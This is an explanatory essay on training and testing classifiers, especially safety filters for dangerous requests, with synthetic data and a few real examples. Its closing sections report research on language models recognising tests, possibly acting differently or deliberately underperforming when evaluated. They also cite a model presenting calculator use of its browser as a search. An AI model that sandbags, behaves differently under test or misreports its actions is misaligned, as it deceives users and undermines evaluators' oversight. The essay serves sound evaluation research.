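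But resampling did damage calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. The predicted odds of cancer were about 3.7 times too high with SMOTE and 4.5 times too high with discarding examples. A doctor who referred every patient with a predicted risk above 30% would have done more harm than good by the study's measure, which subtracts the harm of unnecessary treatment from the benefit of necessary treatment.

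These results are mostly consistent with the gains on Phoneme. Extra examples can do little to improve a logistic regression with three predictors, but a random forest can use them to draw finer divisions.

### Turning a training score into a real probability

Most of the damage to calibration comes from the altered base rate, which a builder can correct exactly. Let π_t be the share of dangerous examples in the training data and η_t(x) the label probability there. Dividing the probability of danger by the probability of no danger turns Bayes' rule into a product:

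η_t(x)/[1 − η_t(x)] = π_t/(1 − π_t) × p1(x)/p0(x)

The same equation holds for real traffic, with η and π in place of η_t and π_t. If p1 and p0 are the same in both, dividing one equation by the other removes the likelihood ratio and leaves

real odds = training odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π_t/(1 − π_t)]

Suppose a filter trained on balanced classes gives a request a score of 0.99, which is odds of 99 to 1. The prior odds in training are 1 to 1, but if one real request in 10,000 is dangerous, the real prior odds are 1 to 9,999. The real odds for this request are therefore 99/9,999, or about 0.0099, so it has roughly a 1% chance of being dangerous. It would need a training score of 0.9999 to have an even chance. Flagging it can still be the better choice. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag any request whose real odds exceed 1 to 1,000, which corresponds to a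 training score of about 0.91.

The formula fits the cancer results well. Balancing the classes raised the prior odds from 518/2,177 to 1, a factor of 4.2, and the predicted odds were 3.7 to 4.5 times too high. In simulations, van den Goorbergh and colleagues also refitted the model's intercept on the original data, which estimates the same correction.

The correction can't fix a wrong q1. It multiplies all the odds by the same number, so it never changes which of two inputs scores higher. With the blatant stand-in N(4,1) and balanced classes, the training odds are exp(4x − 8), while the true odds are exp(3x − 4.5). They differ by a factor of exp(x − 3.5), which depends on x, so multiplying by a constant can't remove it. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the corrected boundary is at 4.30 instead of 4.57.

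With a single feature, changing the threshold would correct this boundary, but finding the right threshold requires real examples. No threshold helps when a filter trained on the stand-in ranks the inputs in the wrong order. A filter trained on N(3,1) alone gives the coded requests, which lie around −5, lower scores than almost every benign request, so any threshold low enough to catch them flags nearly all traffic.

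### Weighting the stand-in to match the real class

In principle, real examples can be used to correct for the difference between q1 and p1 through density-ratio weighting. The builder multiplies the loss on each synthetic dangerous example by p1(x)/q1(x). Since q1(x) times this ratio is p1(x), training on unlimited weighted synthetic data gives the same boundary as training on real data. Unlike the importance weighting described earlier, this method compares real and synthetic data only within the dangerous class.

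The weights can vary so much that a few examples dominate. As a rule of thumb, n weighted examples are as informative as n/m unweighted ones, where m is the average squared weight. The table applies this rule to 10,000 synthetic examples when the real dangerous class is N(3,1).

| Stand-in | Average squared weight | Equivalent number of real examples |
|---|---|---|
| N(3, 0.75²) | 1.6 | 6,300 |
| N(4, 1) | 2.7 | 3,700 |
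| N(6, 1) | 8,100 | 1 |
| N(3, 0.5²) | Infinite | No reliable figure |

In the last row, the weight is finite at every x, but it grows so fast in the tails that the average of its square is infinite. A stand-in that lacks variety is therefore worse for weighting than one with moderately exaggerated examples.

The weight is undefined where q1 is zero and p1 is not. Odunlami and colleagues found that generated and real images can be separated almost perfectly, which suggests that this may be common. The builder must also estimate the ratio, usually by training a classifier to tell the real dangerous examples from the synthetic ones and converting its scores into odds. If the classifier separates them perfectly, every synthetic example gets a weight near zero, leaving only the twenty real ones to influence training.

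### How much synthetic data to mix in

Most builders instead mix the two kinds of data and accept some error from the stand-in in return for less noise. Suppose the task is only to estimate the mean of a dangerous class with standard deviation 1. The average of n real examples has a mean squared error of 1/n. An unlimited stand-in has no noise, but its mean is off by δ. Giving the stand-in's mean a weight of λ and the real average a weight of 1 − λ produces an error of

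(1 − λ)²/n + λ²δ²

This is lowest at λ = 1/(1 + nδ²), where it equals 1/(n + 1/δ²). The stand-in is equivalent to 1/δ² real examples, regardless of its size. N(4,1) is off by 1, so it is equivalent to one real example, while a stand-in off by 0.2 is equivalent to 25. With d independent features of the same spread, the figure is d/δ², where δ is the length of the whole offset. This helps explain why flawed synthetic data can be useful to classifiers with many features.

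Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, prove a much more general version. Training minimises (1 − λ) times the average loss on N real examples plus λ times the expected loss on the stand-in. Up to constant factors, the expected loss on new real data is then at most

R* + λξW + (1 − λ) L^(2d/(d+2)) Δ^(2/(d+2))

Here R* is the lowest loss any model in the class can reach, W is a Wasserstein distance between real and synthetic data, and ξ is another constant. L limits how steep the models can be, and d is the effective dimension of the real data. Δ measures how much the result depends on individual examples, and part of it shrinks in proportion to 1/(λN). Increasing the synthetic weight therefore adds error through the second term and removes it through the third, so the loss first falls and then rises. The proof assumes a smooth, strongly convex loss, enough real examples,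 and synthetic data already close to the real data.

For kernel regression, which predicts a number by fitting a smooth function, they also derive the best number of synthetic examples, again up to a constant:

M* ≈ (1 + σ²/D)^(4r/(16r+1)) × N^((12r+1)/(16r+1))

σ² is the noise in the real labels, D measures how far the generator's rule is from the true one, and r describes the smoothness of the problem. Noisy labels and a good generator favour more synthetic data. With r = 2, M* grows roughly as N^0.76, so a builder with 16 times as many real examples should use about half as many synthetic ones for each real one.

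They tested the prediction by training a model to outline lesions on brain scans from patients with multiple sclerosis. With 100 real scans, the validation loss fell and then rose as they increased the number of synthetic images from a quarter to eight times the number of real ones. Noisier synthetic images made the rise sharper. Adding more real scans kept lowering the loss. They recommend one to two synthetic examples per real one, and more only if the generator is exceptionally accurate.

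That advice applies poorly to a safety team with only twenty attacks, because the generator had trained on the remaining scans from the same source, part of a collection of more than 200,000. Only the model was short of real data. The formula's result also depends on how the pixel values are scaled. With raw values it gave 1.96 synthetic images per real one, close to the observed optimum of 2, but with normalised values it gave 0.12.

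*Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues, 2025) used far more synthetic data, with 500 synthetic images per class alongside 16 real ones. On photographs of aircraft, raising the number of synthetic images per class from 100 to 500 improved accuracy from 69.6% to 74.3%. The two results are easier to reconcile if we compare weights instead of counts. On most datasets, Nguyen and colleagues weighted the average loss on real images four times as heavily as the average loss on synthetic ones. The synthetic images therefore had a fifth of the total weight, although they outnumbered the real ones by 31 to 1. In an unweighted mixture of two synthetic examples per real one, the synthetic examples would have two thirds of the weight.

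Their theory divides the inputs into K regions and bounds the loss on real data. The main terms are the loss on synthetic data, how differently the model treats real and synthetic inputs in the same region, and how much its outputs vary within a region. The training method groups similar images and penalises both kinds of difference. The bound assumes that the loss never exceeds some maximum C and changes at a limited rate with the model's output. It also includes the sampling term

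C (1/√n + 1/√g) √(2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ))

for n real and g synthetic examples, where δ is now the chance that the bound fails. With 16 real examples, two regions, unlimited synthetic data and δ = 5%, this term alone is 0.8C. The theory is therefore useful for designing a training method, but it guarantees little about a filter built from a handful of attacks.

*On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* (2026) bounds the change in expected loss using the Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic inputs of each class, while keeping the classes at their real proportions. Like the total variation bound, this one guarantees little when dangerous inputs are rare.

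### Filtering the synthetic examples

Builders can also discard the worst synthetic examples before mixing. *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024) analyses this approach for two Gaussian classes of real data with opposite means and the same spread in every direction. A generator fits a mean and covariance to some real examples and samples new ones, and a share ε of the synthetic labels is wrong. A filter keeps correctly labelled examples with probability φ and wrongly labelled ones with probability ρ. The classifier is linear and uses squared loss, and the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples.

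If training uses only synthetic data and the labels are the only flaw, the result depends on the sign of φ(1 − ε) − ρε. Accuracy falls to guessing when this is zero, which happens at

ε* = 1/(1 + ρ/φ)

Without a filter, ρ equals φ and the critical error rate is 50%. A filter that keeps 80% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones raises the critical rate to 73%. Earlier work with unlimited data had found that accuracy collapses suddenly at the critical rate, but El Firdoussi and colleagues show that it declines gradually when data is limited.

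The formula is reassuring only for random label errors, which partly cancel out. When a language model applies the wrong criterion for danger, its errors are all biased in the same direction, and a filter that uses the same criterion doesn't remove them.

Filtering labels also doesn't fix the inputs. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, a covariance fitted to 500 real examples with 500 features has variances ranging from about 0 to 4. With 50,000 examples, the range is about 0.8 to 1.2. Like SMOTE, a generator fitted to twenty attacks would produce no variation in most directions.

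El Firdoussi and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter language model to prefer safe answers, using 5,000 human-labelled examples and up to 35,000 synthetic ones. They swapped the safe and unsafe answers in some of the synthetic pairs. With a filter that kept 90% of correct pairs and 20% of swapped ones, safety improved steadily as they added synthetic data. With a filter that kept half of each, safety dropped, and any benefit appeared only with very large amounts of synthetic data.

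Filters can also select synthetic examples for usefulness. *GenDataAgent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generated variations of the real images that were hardest for its classifier, then removed probable outliers. This raised a standard network's accuracy on six image datasets by 0.8 to 3.6 percentage points over training on real data alone. Those datasets had plenty of real images, but a team with only twenty real attacks may lack hard examples of attacks to vary.

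### What each additional real example buys

Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of real images per class. The table shows accuracy in percent on three datasets, one with aircraft models as its classes, one with car models and one with flower species. All the rows use the same pretrained image model.

| Training images per class | Aircraft | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 63.1 | 71.8 |
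| 1 real, plus synthetic | 25.3 | 72.1 | 86.1 |
| 4 real, plus synthetic | 51.6 | 86.9 | 96.9 |
| 8 real, plus synthetic | 63.9 | 91.3 | 98.7 |
| 16 real, plus synthetic | 74.3 | 93.1 | 99.3 |
| 16 real, no synthetic | 59.3 | 87.5 | 98.7 |

Combining eight real images with synthetic ones worked at least as well as using 16 real images alone. Going from one real image to four helped far more than going from eight to 16. With a single real image, the method did worse than an older method, which reached 31.1% on aircraft.

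The team used the real images to tune the generator as well as to train the classifier. On aircraft, where the original generator performed poorly, tuning improved accuracy by up to 7 points. On satellite photographs, a classifier trained only on synthetic images reached 80.6% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for real images alone and 94.7% for both. These results depend on a generator that had already been trained on many images of aircraft and flowers. A generator used to produce examples of a new kind of attack may have been trained on much less relevant data.

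Wildlife monitoring is closer to the safety problem, since only one class is rare. In *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes*, Beery, Liu and colleagues (2019) used images from camera traps, which take a photograph when something sets off a heat or motion sensor. Few of the images showed deer. In one approach, the team rendered deer with random positions, directions, poses and lighting, then pasted them onto real photographs that contained no animals. Some of these photographs came from the same places as the test images, which gave those composites the right backgrounds. But the pasted deer were never realistically hidden behind plants.

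Beery and colleagues report that the simulated animals considerably reduced errors on deer, the rare class. Accuracy on deer kept improving as they added more simulated animals, and varied simulations helped most. Some of the improvement might have come from the base rate, because a classifier trained on more deer images is more likely to predict "deer". A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation for Rare Classes Augmented with Synthetic Samples* (2021), offers better evidence against that explanation. By reducing the differences between real and synthetic deer, it significantly improved accuracy on deer over the earlier model without notably lowering accuracy on other animals.

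Only the deer class contained synthetic images, so the classifier could have used signs of rendering as a cue for deer. A few real examples of the class weaken such a cue, but how much depends on their weight in training. Suppose a filter for dangerous requests uses a feature that follows N(0,1) for benign requests and N(3,1) for dangerous ones, and a telltale phrase that appears in all 2,000 synthetic attacks but in no real request. Adding twenty real attacks, with equal total weight for the two classes, puts the boundary for requests without the phrase at 3.04, and the filter misses about half of real attacks in deployment instead of all of them. If the twenty real attacks instead get half of the dangerous class's total weight, the boundary moves to 1.73 and the filter misses 10%.

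Because this cue is perfect, a fully flexible classifier learns about real requests only from the twenty real attacks, and the 2,000 synthetic ones add nothing. Synthetic examples help to the extent that the classifier relies on features they share with real ones. The Nguyen method encourages this by penalising different outputs for similar real and synthetic images.

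## What a score on synthetic tests says about real error

A team that puts its few real attacks into the training set has none left for testing, so it tests on synthetic ones. If these come from the generator that produced the training data, the test data contain the same mistakes as the training data. This is why the test with the blatant stand-in, N(4,1), gave an error of 2.3% when the real error was 9.1%. A larger test only makes the estimate of the error on synthetic data more precise. With 10,000 synthetic examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.0% to 2.6%, well below the real error.

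Synthetic tests can also overstate real error. Suppose the stand-in is too subtle, following N(2,1) while real dangerous inputs follow N(3,1). With equal base rates and costs, training puts the boundary at 1. The synthetic error is then 15.9%, but the real error is again 9.1%. The earlier test understated that same error by a factor of four, while this one overstates it by about 75%.

### Bracketing the real detection rate

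Suppose a filter catches 99% of synthetic attacks, and these attacks represent 95% of real ones. Nothing is known about the other 5%. If the filter catches none of those, it catches 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, of all real attacks. If it catches all of them, it catches about 99%. The miss rate is therefore between 0.95% and 5.95%, a sixfold range.

If coverage is c and the filter catches a share s of the covered attacks, the real detection rate lies between cs and cs + (1 − c). This range is 1 − c wide, however many synthetic attacks the team tests.

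Without real examples, the coverage figure must come from expert judgement. If the experts think coverage is 80%, the bracket runs from 79% to 99%. The synthetic attacks also have to occur in the same proportions as real ones. If some kinds are up to five times as common in reality as in the test, the filter could miss up to 5% of covered attacks instead of 1%, and at 95% coverage the lower limit falls from 94% to 90%. Attackers can also repeat whatever gets through, which raises the uncovered share of attacks above 5%.

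### Showing that a system can fail

A builder can use a synthetic test to estimate how often a system fails, to decide which of two systems fails less, or to show that a system can fail in a particular way. The third use requires the least from the synthetic data, because one example is enough as long as the system would also fail on a real input of that kind.

Cheng and colleagues define this condition exactly in a standard for driving tests called safety-aware fidelity. A scenario description lists what is in a scene, such as a nearby car, a distant car and rain. They translate the system's output into the same format and keep only the entries that matter for safety, here the nearby car. A synthetic image has safety-aware fidelity if at least one real image with the same description would lead to the same safety-relevant output. If a detector misses the nearby car in such an image, it would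 also miss it in some real scene. Because the definition requires only one matching real image, it doesn't establish how often the failure would occur.

The study tested the idea on 90 street photographs, several sets of synthetic counterparts and three object detectors. It counted two kinds of disagreement for objects large enough to matter. In the first, a detector missed an object in the photograph but found it in the counterpart, so a synthetic test would have overlooked a real problem. In the second, the detector found the object in the photograph but missed it in the counterpart, so the test would have reported a problem that did not exist.

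For one detector, the total ranged from 215 to 244 with the best generator, depending on the images' contrast, brightness and sharpness. With the worst generator it ranged from 592 to 610, so the choice of generator mattered much more than these adjustments. The best settings differed between detectors, so a test set tuned for one may suit another less well. Because the team chose and evaluated the settings on the same 90 images, the benefit would probably be smaller on new images.

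Newer generators can produce scenes that test drivers are unlikely to meet. Waymo (2026) describes a model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that can simulate events ranging from a tornado to an encounter with an elephant. According to The Decoder, the model combines Genie 3's broad world knowledge with driving data and was further trained to produce lidar readings (laser measurements of distance). Such scenes might show that a car brakes too late for an elephant, but they cannot provide a crash rate on their own, because that also depends on how often elephants walk onto roads. If the simulated lidar readings of the elephant are wrong, the test result, pass or fail, may not hold for a real one.

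Tests for dangerous capabilities in language models involve a similar inference. Evaluators cannot let a model carry out the dangerous task, so they often substitute a proxy, a harmless task they believe requires the same skills. Success shows the model has the skills the proxy requires, but it is evidence of danger only if the proxy includes the hardest parts of the real task. Failure is also ambiguous, because the proxy may include difficulties that the real task does not, or the model may have lacked a suitable tool.

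### When a ranking carries over

A ranking of systems can be right even when all their estimated error rates are wrong. Xu and colleagues studied this for two types of model, A and B. Let R_A and R_B be the real errors of the best models of each type after training on real data, and let R′_A and R′_B be their real errors after training on synthetic data. The ranking is consistent if

(R_A − R_B)(R′_A − R′_B) > 0

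Suppose A is better with real training data. No model of type B can have a real error below R_B, however it was trained, so A stays ahead as long as R′_A is below R_B. In other words, the ranking survives if

R′_A − R_A < R_B − R_A

If A has an error of 5% and B has an error of 9%, training on synthetic data can add almost 4 points to A's error and any amount to B's, and A will still have the lower error. The error levels stay accurate only if the training adds nothing to either.

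The ranking can still reverse when every synthetic label is correct, as in this example adapted from the same paper. Inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the positive ones are dangerous. Both types of model flag inputs whose distance from zero exceeds a threshold, so neither can represent the true rule. Type A can use any threshold from 0 to 1/2, while type B can use only those between 1/4 and 1/3. In the real data 90% of inputs are positive, but in the synthetic data only 10% are.

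| Training data | Threshold for A | Real error of A | Threshold for B | Real error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 10% | 1/4 | 30% |
| Synthetic | 1/2 | 50% | 1/3 | 37% |

Type A has more freedom, which helps when the training inputs are right and hurts when they are wrong.

Xu's team also prove a general guarantee. They measure the mismatch in inputs by how quickly extreme density ratios become rare. The share of real inputs that are at least C times as dense in the real data as in the synthetic data must be at most V/C^a for every C of 1 or more, and the same must hold with the two datasets exchanged. Let Φ_A and Φ_B be the excess errors of the two types after training on real data. The ranking is consistent if

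4K‖η_s − η‖^r + 4‖η_s − η‖ ≤ Φ_B − KΦ_A^r

where r = a²/(a + 1)² and K depends only on V and a. As before, ‖η_s − η‖ is the root-mean-square error in the label probability.

If the real and synthetic inputs have the same distribution, K and r are both 1, and the condition becomes 8‖η_s − η‖ ≤ Φ_B − Φ_A. With a gap of 4 percentage points between the two types, the condition holds if the synthetic label probability is off by at most half a point. If type A includes the Bayes-optimal classifier and the synthetic label probabilities are correct, the ranking is safe for any finite V and positive a.

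Otherwise, the guarantee weakens quickly. In one of the paper's examples, the real density is 2x and the synthetic density is 2 − 2x, for x between 0 and 1. This gives V = 2, a = 1, K ≈ 4.76 and r = 1/4. Even if type A's excess error were only 0.01 percentage points, type B's would have to be about 48 percentage points for the theorem to apply.

Rankings were more reliable than this in simulations. Xu and colleagues compared linear classifiers that used different features, drawing some training inputs from the real distribution and the rest uniformly. The table shows how often the ranking was right in 100 runs when a random forest supplied the labels.

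| Share of inputs from the real distribution | Two wrong models, small gap | Two wrong models, larger gap | Correct model against any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 60% | 100% |
| 40% | 39% | 81% | 100% |
| 60% | 72% | 97% | 100% |
| 80% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The correct model always won, but with poor inputs, the comparison between two similar models was worse than a coin toss.

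These results come from testing every model on real data. A builder without real examples has to rank finished filters by their synthetic scores, which is riskier. For example, a filter trained on the blatant stand-in has its boundary at 2, while the best possible filter has its boundary at 1.5. On a test drawn from the blatant stand-in, the trained filter has the lower error, at 2.3% against 3.7%. On real data it has the higher error, at 9.1% against 6.7%. The worse filter scores better on the synthetic test because it was trained on the same stand-in.

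If the synthetic test misstates each filter's error by at most e, it ranks two filters correctly whenever their measured errors differ by more than 2e. Comparisons are also more reliable when the systems have similar flaws, which may be why synthetic and real error were so closely correlated across the 90 architectures that Odunlami's team trained on the same synthetic images.

### What a few real cases can establish

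Even a few real cases can put an upper limit on the real error. A filter with true miss rate p catches all of n independent attacks with probability (1 − p)^n. If the filter catches all n, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, which is roughly 3/n.

| Real attacks tested | Missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
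| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A filter that catches all twenty attacks from an incident report could therefore still miss one real attack in seven.

The calculation assumes that the test attacks are a random sample of those the filter will face, and that nobody used them to train the filter or set its threshold. Three hundred rewordings of ten attacks are closer to ten independent cases than to 300. Even if the filter catches 300 independent synthetic attacks, the 1% upper limit on its miss rate applies only to the kinds of real attacks they represent. If those kinds make up 95% of real attacks, the overall miss rate could still be as high as 5.9%, with 5 percentage points coming from the attacks not represented.

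### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

Labels are often scarcer than data. A company may have millions of real conversations but few that a person has checked. A language model can label the rest, but its mistakes bias the result. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses the human labels to estimate this bias and subtract it.

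Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives dangerous help.

1. A language model labels N = 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and marks 4.0% of them as dangerous.
2. People label another n = 1,000 random conversations and mark 3.0% as dangerous.
3. The language model labels the same 1,000 and marks 4.2%, so on average it overcounts by 1.2 percentage points.
4. The corrected estimate is 4.0% − 1.2% = 2.8%.

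If f is the machine's label for a conversation and y is the human one, each 1 for dangerous and 0 for safe, the formula is

estimate = (average of f over the N conversations) − (average of f − y over the n conversations)

The 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 √(variance of (f − y)/n + variance of f/N)

Suppose the machine and the people disagree on 16 of the 1,000 conversations, 14 that only the machine marked and two that only the people marked. Combining both sets of labels then gives an interval of 2.8% ± 0.8 points. The human labels alone would give 3.0% ± 1.1 points, and matching the combined precision would take about 1,800 of them. The machine's labels alone would give 4.0% ± 0.1 points, a narrow interval around the wrong value.

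Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on problems whose answers were already known. To detect deforestation in the Amazon, they needed 21 human-checked plots of land when they also used satellite-based predictions, instead of 35. Across six such comparisons, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 60%. Intervals computed from the uncorrected predictions did not contain the true value.

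A poor machine labeller can make the result less precise than using the human labels alone. Multiplying the machine's labels by a weight λ in both parts of the formula can prevent this. Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives the original formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the labeller is biased. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ automatically and reports that the result is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone or the original method.

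The basic method assumes that both sets of conversations come from the same distribution. If the 100,000 conversations are synthetic and the 1,000 are real, the correction removes the machine labeller's bias on real conversations, but the estimate is still off by the difference between the share of synthetic conversations the machine would mark and the share of real ones it would mark.

Synthetic cases can still be useful if they are paired with real ones. A car company could take descriptions of randomly chosen real scenes, simulate them all, and record what its system does. For a few of those scenes, it would also record what the system does in reality. The simulated outcome would then serve as the machine's label and the real outcome as the human label. The 90 matched photographs in Cheng's experiment could supply such a correction, though an imprecise one.

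None of this solves the problem that dangerous conversations may be very rare. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no dangerous ones, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how often the machine misses them.

### Estimating crash rates from staged danger

Crashes are so rare that testing a self-driving car in ordinary traffic wastes nearly all the testing time. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test, then gives each one less weight. If p(x) is the probability of a course of events x in natural traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate after n tests is

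(1/n) Σ [crash in test i] × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where the bracket is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and a tenth of these incidents end in a crash, so the crash rate is one in 100,000 trips. A tester who stages the cut-in on half of 1,000 trips sees about 50 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the natural cut-in rate divided by the staged rate, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again one in 100,000. In natural traffic, seeing 50 crashes would take about five million trips.

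Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should make a dangerous move, while all other cars drove naturally. Most moments in traffic cannot lead to a crash and only add noise to the training, so the team discarded them. In a test on 400 metres of simulated two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps.

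Crashes then occurred in about one test in 300, compared with one in six million in simulated natural traffic. After weighting, the crash rates agreed to within the precision of the experiment, both overall and for each type of crash. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. The team also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. The two tracks needed only 156 and 117 tests, while natural traffic would have required more than 20 million at each.

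The estimate is unbiased if the test gives some probability to every course of events that could lead to a crash in natural traffic. But if some of those probabilities are too small, a test can still underestimate the crash rate. One version of the network, trained on situations it had selected itself, produced more and more crashes during training, yet the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. It probably generated some kinds of crash too rarely, so they would almost never appear in the test but would carry enormous weights when they did.

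Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that the estimate has the same expected value as a test in simulated natural traffic. They built that simulation from large datasets of human driving, and it determines p(x) in every weight. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be half the true rate, however many tests the team runs. The traffic model also assumes that a driver's next move depends only on the current positions and speeds of the cars. It covers road layouts and other vehicles but leaves out factors such as weather.

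A safety filter for text has no comparable traffic model. Nobody knows how likely an attacker is to write a given request, and attackers adapt to the filter, whereas ordinary drivers do not adapt to a particular car in the same way.

### Language models that recognise tests

A language model may be able to tell when a test is artificial. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured this at OpenAI by giving GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour, from both tests and real use, and asking it which were which. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests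 came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These features are source cues, and a system that can detect them could behave differently on tests and in real use. Other models have the same ability to a lesser degree. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records from tests and real use. Their AUC at telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three major companies did better than its predecessors. The measurement also had a source cue, since the identity of the model that wrote the replies in a real conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, and every judge rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use.

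Studies of open models also find that their internal activations distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes separated the two in all six models examined, with an AUC above 0.7. That paper cites evidence that the ability grows with model size, while *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, attributes it mainly to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

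A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition unprompted, and the evidence about behaviour is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning about being tested reduced a model's covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing the internal signals for test awareness also changed safety-related behaviour. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour, and another in which compliance differed by more than 1% in only five of 25 models.

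A builder cannot apply a standard correction for this effect because even its direction is uncertain. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has inferred that actions in a simulation have no consequences. It may also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, which would make failure on a proxy task even weaker evidence of safety.

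One check is to count how often a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate in safety tests with the rate on prompts from real use. The rates were similar for the language model Beam, except in a jailbreak test. The report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Replaying real conversations

Tests can also be built from real traffic. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about having used a tool. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Only the final reply in each conversation is artificial, and GPT-5.2 classified the replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as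 it did real ones.

The method was best at predicting the direction of change. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covers, it was right 92% of the time, while predictions based on those prompts were right 54% of the time.

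The method was less reliable at predicting the rates themselves. Predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but one was about 21 times too low. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which was predicted to happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but happened in 35.2. The team attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product, which they say they have since addressed. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were usually better for the rates that changed most.

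The method can also reveal new failures. The calculator trick first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. But the trick is a single, fairly common behaviour, and the team found it in retrospect.

The same grader produced both the predictions and the "real" rates, so their agreement cannot reveal label-rule error in the grader.

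Agents that use tools are harder to replay because the tool results depend on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the result of each action. At first, a judge model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

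Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay the public WildChat conversations. In OpenAI's tests, predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time.

Replaying past conversations can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, and a million replays without a failure are still consistent with a rate of three per million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to produce failures and then correcting for that selection, much as Feng's team did for crashes. They add that even this would miss a danger that arises only from a new ability of the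 model, if no earlier conversation would lead the model to use that ability.
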